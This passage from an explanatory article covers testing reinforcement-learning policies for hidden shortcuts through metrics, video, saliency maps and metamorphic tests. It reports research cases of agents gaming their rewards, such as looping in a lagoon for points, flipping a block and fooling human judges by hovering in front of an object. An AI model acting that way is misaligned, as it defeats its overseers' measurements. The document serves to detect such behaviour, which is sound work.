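# Testing reinforcement-learning policies for hidden shortcuts: training metrics, behavioural tests and visual inspection

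## Policies, rewards and the shortcuts a policy can learn

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to act well. The program acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that score the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase those rewards. A shortcut is a way of earning reward that works in training but is not the behaviour the designers intended. It can stay hidden for a long time because the score is high and the program may look competent on video.

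### The loop of observation, action and reward

A mouse looking for cheese in a maze illustrates the basic terms. The mouse is the agent, and the maze, including the cheese, is the environment. At each step, the agent gets an observation, here a picture of the maze from above, and takes an action (up, down, left or right). The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward, which is 1 if the mouse has just reached the cheese and 0 otherwise. The state is the complete description of the maze at one moment. An observation may leave out part of the state, for example if the mouse sees only the corridor ahead.

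An episode is one run, from the starting square until the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Many training methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route scores slightly better.

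The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from random parameters, runs many episodes and shifts the parameters towards values that raise the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts, describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy's own choices. The training seed sets the random starting point of a training run, and different seeds can produce different policies from identical code.

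Much of this training happens in a simulator, a program that stores the current state and computes the next one from the agent's action. Simulators are cheap and can often run faster than real time. They can also generate a new maze for every episode, so memorising one route doesn't help.

### Why a high return does not settle what the policy learned

If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, a policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner make the same moves and earn the same return. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on mazes like these. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

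The point is general, and the proof is short. Write τ for a trajectory (the states and actions of one episode), R(τ) for its return, ρ₀ for the distribution of starting states, and S(π) for the set of states that policy π can reach in the training environment. Then:

The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the expected return J(π) is the average of R(τ) under this distribution.

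If π′(a | s) = π(a | s) for every action a and every state s in S(π), then P(τ | π′) = P(τ | π) for every τ, so J(π′) = J(π).

The first line depends only on the policy's choices in states that an episode reaches. Outside S(π), π′ can do anything. In the maze example, the state includes the layout, so every maze with the cheese somewhere else lies outside S(π). Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) use the same fact in another form in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*: expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

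Testing a policy on fresh mazes from the same generator can catch memorisation of the training mazes, but it misses a shortcut that also works in the new ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show why with a toy image classifier. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

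A policy can learn the wrong goal even if the misleading cue sometimes fails in training. If the cheese lies away from the corner in a small fraction α of training mazes, and returns are scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most α in average return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, as real training does. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC, where β is the share of deployment mazes that separate the two goals and C is a lower bound on a wrong-goal policy's loss in each of them. So if 1 training maze in 200 separates cheese from corner, a run that ends within 0.01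 of the best possible return may have produced either policy. The theorem shows that the bad policy is possible but doesn't estimate how likely training is to find it.

In both of these cases the misleading cue came from the designers' choice of mazes or pictures, but it can also come from a policy's own routine. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The right goal earns +1, the wrong one −1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Once the agent always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can tell the right goal from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any return. In tests, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze slid the trained agents from one path to the other, and their performance dropped because they could no longer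 pick the right goal. The agents could have switched paths in the original maze too, but after training they no longer did. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, describes such habits as effective only within the trajectories the agent typically follows.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that when several policies are equally good, the one that training produces depends on which is easiest to learn with the training method and on chance, including the random initial parameters. Finding no shortcut in a policy trained from one seed is therefore evidence about that policy, but only weak evidence about the next run of the same code.

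### Four kinds of shortcut and their usual names

It helps to sort shortcuts by where the gap lies between what the designers wanted and what earned the reward.

A policy can exploit a loophole in the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a block-stacking task in which the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A policy can also exploit a flaw in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hide-and-seek game in which the seekers "surfed" on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. In other cases, the policy follows a proxy cue instead of the goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and an agent still ran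 there after the coin was moved. A policy may also fool the person or system judging it, as a simulated hand did by hovering between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

| Kind of shortcut | Usual names | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole in the reward | Reward hacking, specification gaming | The return can stay high in new test cases; a separate measure of the task is low |
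| Flaw in the simulator | Reward hacking, specification gaming | The return stays high until someone corrects the flaw |
| Proxy cue followed instead of the goal | Goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning | The return falls once cue and goal are in different places |
| Behaviour that fools the judge | Reward hacking, specification gaming | The judge's score stays high; a measurement the judge did not make disagrees |

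The right-hand column matters most to a tester. When the reward is correct, a lower return in a changed environment is a useful sign of a shortcut. But a policy that exploits a loophole in the reward itself can earn an excellent return in every environment, so testers can't rely on the return to detect it.

Papers use these terms less consistently than the table does. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which concerns language models, associates reward hacking with exploits that a model learns in training, and it studies specification gaming in deployment. A report that a policy "shows no reward hacking"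 therefore means little unless it lists which of the four kinds the tests covered.

Whether a shortcut counts as a flaw in the reward or in the environment depends partly on how developers fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe agents commanding units in the strategy game StarCraft II that learned to move them out of the area the agents controlled, where the game's built-in player took over and fought fairly well. The developers changed the boundary, which makes the fault a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that if the developers had added a penalty for leaving the area instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

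Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking mathematically. A written reward is "unhackable" with respect to the true one if raising the expected return under the first can never lower it under the second. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Almost any written reward that differs slightly from the intended one is therefore hackable in principle. Tests are needed to show whether training produces a policy that exploits the difference.

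Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward was right but the policy still pursues something else when conditions change. Shortcut learning is the widest of the four terms. It comes from research on classifiers, and Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as its form in reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the policy learns a wrong goal, from shortcut learning, where it learns a wrong rule for acting. The coloured-signal maze shows the difference, because the trained agent has no rival goal there, but its rule for acting fails when something pushes it off its path.

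### Shortcut, incompetence or legitimate surprise

A policy can fail a test because it has learned a shortcut or just because it is bad at the task. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map because it could no longer navigate competently. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and kept collecting negative reward. The agent had learned a shortcut, using its partner's path as a proxy for the correct order.

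A sign of a learned shortcut is that the policy still acts skilfully when the setting changes but gets worse results. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by asking whether the pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary, unoptimised rule does. Shah and colleagues also require that the policy still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally check by asking whether a little more training would bring out the right behaviour. For cases where the written reward may be faulty, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy optimised for that reward as hacking it if the policy earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving.

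The remedy depends on whether an agent fails because it is incompetent or because it pursues the wrong goal. For an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its surroundings, a better model should reduce incompetence. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model could make matters worse if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

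A policy can also follow a shortcut only in part. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes, but it did not ignore apples. Counting apples and shields describes this policy better than a test that can only return "shortcut" or "no shortcut".

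Unexpected behaviour can also be welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that players thought the operator had made a mistake, as AlphaGo developer David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way*. The move became famous as Move 37 and helped win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and say that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. That seems right if one looks only at the policy. But the specification separates them, because winning at Go was exactly what the developers wanted, whereas a raised bottom face was a poor proxy for a stacked block.

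Whether a behaviour counts as a shortcut can depend on what the designer wanted. Dharna and colleagues removed the rule that ended an episode when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid then fell over at once and propelled itself forward with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. This was a useful result for the researchers, who were searching for varied gaits, but it would be a failure for someone who wanted a robot that walks. It helps to write down what counts as success, and what is off limits, before looking at what the policy does, because afterwards it is too easy to adjust the intention to fit the result.

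### The evidence available to a tester

Video is the first of three sources of evidence about which policy a training run has produced. In the StarCraft case, rewards were going up and the researchers thought training was on course until they looked at what the units were doing. But visual inspection has limits, even with images that mark what a policy attends to. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that such images can suggest an agent uses all the relevant objects when it relies on a shortcut.

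Logged metrics are the second way to detect shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, insists on recording real task metrics separately from the training reward. It gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A battery log reveals this problem, which the return does not show.

The third is designed tests, in which the tester moves the goal, simplifies the task, corrects the simulator or pushes the agent off its usual path. Video and logs from ordinary training episodes cover only the states the policy already visits. A designed test can put the agent in other states, where two policies with the same return may act differently.

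## What watching the agent shows and what it misses

Watching a policy act usually takes less effort than any other test, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of the machine-learning library, recommends it near the top because video can show things that learning curves (plots of progress over training) do not, such as an exploit in a video game.

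### Faults that are obvious on video

The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

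This run looks like a success on a learning curve, but video makes the fault obvious, even to a viewer who hadn't thought of lagoons beforehand. Video can also help find the cause. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon, so the reward function alone would not have been enough to predict the problem.

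Another example comes from Pokémon Red. The agent's developer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, hoping that this would make it explore. The agent quickly left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden looked at that spot and found animated water, flowers and walking characters, which kept producing screens that counted as new. Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem.

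These faults were easy to see because the behaviour looked nothing like the intended behaviour. Inspection is much weaker when a shortcut looks right.

### The camera can hide the fault

A single camera image contains little information about depth. A hand in front of an object and a hand around it can look the same, and a policy can learn to exploit this if its reward depends on the image.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an example of this from an experiment with DeepMind that replaced the written reward with human judgements. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the policy on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify but easy to judge by eye. In a grasping task, however, the simulated hand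 mentioned earlier hovered in front of the object, where it looked to the evaluators as if it had taken hold.

The team solved the problem in that task by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, so the evaluators could easily estimate how far away things were. A second camera at a right angle to the first would also have shown the gap between hand and object.

In CoastRunners, the reward did not depend on the video, so watching it could show that the score was misleading, but in the grasping task the reward was based on the video itself. A tester who inspects such a policy through the same camera repeats the judgement that the policy learned to satisfy, and is likely to make the same mistake. Inspection should therefore include at least one view that played no part in training.

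### Ordinary episodes can look the same under both rules

Watching an agent can't reveal a shortcut that produces the same movements as the intended rule, even with better cameras. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) showed that policies can play Pong well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

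The shortcut works because the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran the game for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. A policy that lines up its paddle with the opponent's will therefore make almost the same moves as one that lines it up with the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on screen.

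The researchers discovered the shortcut through a readable policy they had built, a decision tree that uses named quantities such as distances between objects. In the state they examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary neural-network policies, which had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, compared with 14.6 for human players. When they made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the policies' scores fell to the level of random play.

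This drop alone doesn't prove the explanation, because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training and might confuse even a policy that follows the ball. But the decision tree's rule also points to the shortcut. A version of the tree policy trained without the opponent's position could play both the normal and the altered game, so the task clearly did not require seeing the opponent.

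Even expert viewers can miss a shortcut. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues deliberately trained agents to rely on a false cue. They added "hint pixels" to the screen in three Atari games and trained agents to predict an expert player's actions. The pixels helped one group make the predictions, while a control group saw random ones. All the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers knew what they had planted, but could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

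### Images of what the policy attends to can mislead

A saliency map, also called an importance map, is a heat map over the policy's input image that marks the areas with the most influence on its output. It seems to offer what video lacks, a view of the reasons for an action. One common method covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes:

S(m, n) = ‖F(x) − F(xₘₙ)‖

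Here x is the original image, xₘₙ is the same image with the patch at position (m, n) covered, F is the network's output, and the bars mean the distance between the two outputs. Repeating this calculation across the image produces the map. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or mask whole objects.

Saliency maps sometimes expose a shortcut. In the hint-pixel experiment, they showed a clear difference between the two groups of agents in all three games. But the conditions were favourable, because the false cue was in a part of the screen that a competent player had no reason to use, and the researchers knew where it was.

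In Pong, the cue was the opponent's paddle, which a good player would also watch. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, which fits a policy that meets the ball and aims it past the opponent, but also one that copies the opponent's height and uses the ball a little. A map can show that the opponent's paddle affects the action, but not how the policy uses it. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that their results cast serious doubt on how faithful such maps are.

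The problem extends beyond Pong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. This is a better test than editing the image, because covering or blurring pixels can produce pictures the game would never generate, and a network's response to those may mean little.

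- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps light up around a "tunnel" through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. The response depended heavily on location.
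- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Similar maps therefore accompanied quite different behaviour.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they got closer, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. The researchers measured this over 1,000 frames and found only weak correlations, some positive and some negative. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

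The last case is an especially useful warning to testers because a pattern seen in the saliency maps disappeared when someone measured it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses to test. They suggest that each hypothesis state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. For Breakout, this gives "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it". A tester can then move the tunnel to see whether the hypothesis is wrong.

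Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, found a similar disagreement in simulated control. They trained policies to move two robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a red ball using camera images. Some policies also received readings from the arm's joints. They trained some with domain randomisation, which randomly changes the colours and textures of the scene. They then placed a red cube near the target as a distraction and compared the saliency maps with the success rates.

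| Policy | Saliency on the red cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, no randomisation, camera only | Large | 99.5% | 27.4% |
| Jaco, no randomisation, camera and joint readings | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Fetch, randomisation, camera only | None | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomisation, camera and joint readings | Visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |

A tester who relied on the maps would have cleared the second Jaco policy, although the cube ruined its performance as badly as the first policy's. For Fetch, the maps flagged the policy that the cube harmed less. This comparison is imperfect because the maps came from the best training run in each condition, while the success rates were averaged over all the runs. When the best runs were tested alone, with the cube in nine different places, both Jaco policies still succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. Both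 Fetch policies succeeded about half the time, so the difference between them disappeared.

The way a map is made also affects what it shows. Dai and colleagues first covered patches with a blur, as earlier researchers had done, but some policies confused the blurred patch with the target, so the map partly showed the effect of the blur itself. They then replaced the blur with the matching patch from an average of many frames, which is roughly what the policy would normally see there. Even with this improvement, the response to the robot's arm in one map was so faint that it seemed absent at first, although the policy had no other way to locate the arm.

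### Rare failures need more videos than people watch

So far the fault was present in every episode, whether or not a viewer could recognise it. Other faults appear only now and then. If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, and a tester watches n episodes drawn independently at random, then:

P(no failure in n episodes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy fails 1.4 percent of the time, a tester who watches 20 videos has about a 75 percent chance (0.986²⁰) of seeing no failure and reporting that the policy looked fine.

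By the same formula, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) videos, which is 213 in this example. Watching 20 videos without seeing a failure rules out only failure rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

These figures are optimistic because they depend on the episodes being independent and the viewer recognising every failure. Twenty recordings of the same maze from nearly the same starting square may give little more information than one. If the viewer recognises only a share d of the failures, the chance of missing the fault rises to (1 − dp)ⁿ. A viewer who catches half the failures needs 427 episodes instead of 213.

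If a shortcut works in every ordinary episode, watching more videos of those episodes won't show it failing. A tester could watch the Pong policy win for weeks without seeing the fault. Finding it requires changing the environment.

### How well people spot a flawed policy

Researchers can measure the share d. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people who were not machine-learning experts to find a flawed agent in Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. The researchers trained one normal agent and one that could not see its own ship, and made sure that the two agents' average scores were almost equal.

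Participants played the game for five minutes and then watched one complete episode from each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked which agent it was and what it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The participants then studied ten screenshots from each agent, with explanations, and answered the same questions again.

Each explanation was a counterfactual state, a screenshot in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Half the participants saw the original screenshot after a generative model had changed it as little as possible. The other half saw the most similar real frame from a large set of recorded games.

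| | Found the flawed agent from video | Found it after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images (30 people) | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest real frames (30 people) | 63% | 47% |

From video alone, 36 of the 60 participants chose correctly, slightly better than chance. In the group with generated images, nobody could name the specific flaw after watching the videos, although guessing among the four options would be right a quarter of the time. After the explanations, 60 percent of them could. The generated images helped because they never moved the flawed agent's ship, a sign that its position made no difference to what the agent did. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports the same sign in a flawed Space Invaders agent, with two different image-generation methods.

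The second group had the same extra time and number of screenshots but didn't improve, so practice alone can't explain the first group's gain. The second group's score fell, though the drop could be due to chance. Participants found it confusing that the nearest real frame often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra aliens. So adding an explanation doesn't always help viewers more than the video alone.

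The researchers chose this flaw because it was hard to see, so the study doesn't show that people miss flaws in general. They had first tried an agent that could see only half the screen, which played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets, which spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Viewers could easily spot such faults. The figure of roughly 60 percent applies to subtle flaws in agents that score well, which is the case that matters most for shortcuts.

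People are poor judges of how well they can identify an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants used several kinds of explanation to work out which goal a Pacman agent was pursuing. Their confidence correlated only very weakly with their accuracy, and the explanations led them to overestimate how well they could identify the goal. A reviewer's statement that a policy "clearly understands the task" is therefore weak evidence, even if the reviewer has studied such explanations.

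### A procedure for inspecting a policy

The following steps keep the strengths of visual inspection and reduce the errors described above.

1. Write down predictions before playing any video. For each suspected shortcut, describe an event in which it would look different from the intended behaviour, and what the policy should do there. If no ordinary episode contains such an event, video can't settle the question. Put any claim based on a saliency map into the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

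2. Use the formula to choose the number of episodes, and draw them at random from all the layouts and starting states that matter. Report the number with the verdict, as in "no failures in 213 random episodes".

3. Add the extreme cases as a separate set: the episodes with the lowest return, the longest ones and the ones with the highest return. The highest matter because a policy like the CoastRunners boat does best by its own score when it is exploiting the reward. It can also help to search recordings for a particular event. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that returns up to four randomly chosen videos matching a query, so that users can look for whatever triggers a change in a faulty agent's behaviour. Failures in these selected sets say nothing about the overall failure rate.

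4. Record each episode from several camera angles, including one that played no part in the reward. Add depth cues where contact or distance matters, and show the policy's own observation next to the wider view.

5. Keep recordings from different stages of training. Farama Foundation's *Recording Agents*, part of the documentation for the simulation library Gymnasium, shows how to do this automatically. Its example runs from random behaviour at episode 0 to competent performance at episode 1,000. Look for the point where the behaviour changes as well as for improvement, because a policy can also become more competent at a shortcut.

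6. Hide the returns from the reviewers, and mix in episodes from a policy with a known flaw. Have each reviewer write down a verdict before discussing it with the others. The share of planted failures they catch gives a rough estimate of d for that kind of flaw.

7. For every oddity, write down what change to the environment would make it better or worse, then make that change and run the policy again.

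## Stating the intended behaviour as automatic checks

A viewer can judge at a glance whether an agent reached its goal sensibly, but a program needs explicit rules to do so. The agent must end at the goal, damage nothing on the way, avoid pointless detours, and change its destination if the goal moves. Each requirement suits a different kind of oracle, the rule that decides whether a policy passed a test case.

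### Success predicates on the final state

A success predicate is a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state, usually checked at the end of the episode. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) used such predicates to test five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. To pass "pick up", the arm must grasp the object and lift it by at least 0.02 m for five consecutive frames. To pass "move near", it must bring one object within 0.05 m of another.

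For navigation, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that the agent issue a "done" action and that the program measure the distance to the goal at that moment. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the goal by chance counts as successful. The paper measures distance along the shortest walkable path, because a goal behind a wall can be close in a straight line but far to walk. The default threshold for success is twice the agent's body width, which is 0.4 m for an agent 0.2 m wide.

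Distance thresholds vary a lot, but *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for agents that follow written directions. It also defines a second success rate, which counts an episode if the agent came within the threshold at any step. A large gap between the two rates shows that the policy often reaches the goal but does not stop there. A maze policy that runs past the cheese to the corner it usually goes to would produce this gap.

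Success predicates need exact object positions, which a simulator stores but a real robot must estimate. Wan, Yue and colleagues make this point in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot policies. They also note that a run can satisfy a final-state predicate and still fail the task, because the predicate doesn't check what happened earlier.

### Conditions that must hold at every step

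To check a requirement such as "never crash", the program has to examine the whole run. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) count a run as failed if any state in it meets a failure condition, such as a collision in a two-lane highway driving game. Other requirements concern timing, such as the rule that a robot's gripper must not open until the cup it holds is over the table. Wan and colleagues describe SafeManip, which turns timing rules for robot arms into small state machines, runs them over recorded simulations and reports when each violation happened and how long it lasted.

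A condition can also return a number. If a robot arm must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and dₜ is the distance at step t, the margin of a run is:

m = minₜ (dₜ − 0.5)

A run that comes within 0.45 m has a margin of −0.05 and fails. One that comes within 0.52 m passes with a margin of only 0.02, so it is a near miss worth watching.

Success rates cannot replace these checks. According to Wan and colleagues, benchmarks that measure safety separately from success consistently show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

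### Comparison with a reference policy or planner

A violation doesn't always mean the policy is flawed, because traffic can make a crash unavoidable. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and F*(s) the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve from s. Eniser and colleagues define a bug as a state where F(π, s) > F*(s). Finding F* is usually impractical. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning.

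A reference policy can help even if it is not optimal. If it succeeds where the tested policy fails, from the same start and with the same random events, the failure was avoidable. This is strong evidence of a fault, but not proof when the environment is random, because a decision that causes a crash in one run may be the best choice on average.

In control tasks, the reference can be a scripted expert. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, keeps a test case only if its expert passes, as Song, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026). If a policy fails one of these cases, an impossible layout can't be the reason.

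In navigation, a planner with a full map can supply the shortest path. SPL, or success weighted by path length, compares the agent's path with it. Anderson and colleagues define it over N episodes as:

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took.

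Suppose the goal is 3 m away through a wall, but the shortest walkable path is 12 m. The agent walks 15 m and issues "done" 0.3 m from the goal, within the 0.4 m threshold. Then S = 1, ℓ = 12 and p = 15, so the episode scores 12/15 = 0.8. If the agent had walked the same path without issuing "done", it would have scored 0.

An average SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent always succeeds by paths twice as long as necessary, or that it succeeds half the time by perfect paths. Testers should therefore report the success rate as well. The score has other weaknesses:

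- Pausing and turning on the spot cost nothing, and the shortest path may not be the fastest for a robot that turns slowly, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out.
- Scores are not comparable across datasets with different path lengths, according to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020). One wasted metre lowers the score to 0.67 on a 2 m path but only to 0.95 on a 20 m path.
- A simulator that lets agents slide along walls can inflate the score.

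SPL also can't separate the corner-seeking policy from the cheese-seeking one in the original training mazes, where both can score a perfect 1.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation states how behaviour should change, or stay the same, when the test case changes in a known way. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of an addition program, which should return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), whatever that result is.

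Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing policies, give the general form. For a policy it reads:

For all test cases x and y: rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(run(x), run(y))

Here rᵢ describes how the two test cases differ, run(x) is the policy's behaviour in test case x, and rₒ describes how the two behaviours should compare. If every correct policy satisfies the relation, a pair that meets rᵢ but breaks rₒ proves the policy incorrect. However, a policy can satisfy the relation and still be incorrect. For example, "Repainting the walls should not change the route" holds for a policy that seeks the cheese, but also for one that seeks the corner and one that never moves.

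The proof depends on the relation being true of every correct policy. Eniser and colleagues found a kind of relation for which this is easy to show. Removing a car from the highway can't make driving harder, because the decisions that avoided a crash before will still avoid one. If s is the harder state and t the easier one, then F*(t) ≤ F*(s). So if the policy fails more often in the easier state:

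F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t)

The tester can therefore conclude, without knowing F*, that the policy fails in t more often than necessary. But testers estimate F from repeated runs, so a small difference may be noise.

A relation can also expose a wasteful route. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a 20-step navigation plan. If the fourth step is replaced with an irrelevant arm movement and the remaining steps are planned optimally from there, the total should not fall below 20. If it does, the original plan was not the shortest.

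For robot arms, Valle and colleagues compare paths using the Fréchet distance d, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back. Adding an irrelevant object should leave the path almost unchanged, so d ≤ δ for some tolerance δ. Moving the target by a distance Δ should change the path roughly in proportion:

αΔ ≤ d ≤ βΔ

The lower bound catches an arm that keeps reaching for the target's old position. But d does not show whether the arm moved towards the new position, so this relation also needs a success predicate.

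The researchers took 1,864 runs that had passed their success predicates and made five altered versions of each. They counted the failures each type of check found at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Predicate only | Relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The predicates mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the relations also caught collisions, unstable movements and inefficient paths. The totals are a poor measure of how often the models were at fault, because they depend on the tolerances the researchers chose. With tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the measured distances, the relations flagged 77, 48 and 25 percent of the pairs. A less arbitrary method is to run the unaltered test case many times with different random seeds and set the tolerance δ just above the differences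 that chance alone produces.

### Listing rival explanations before testing

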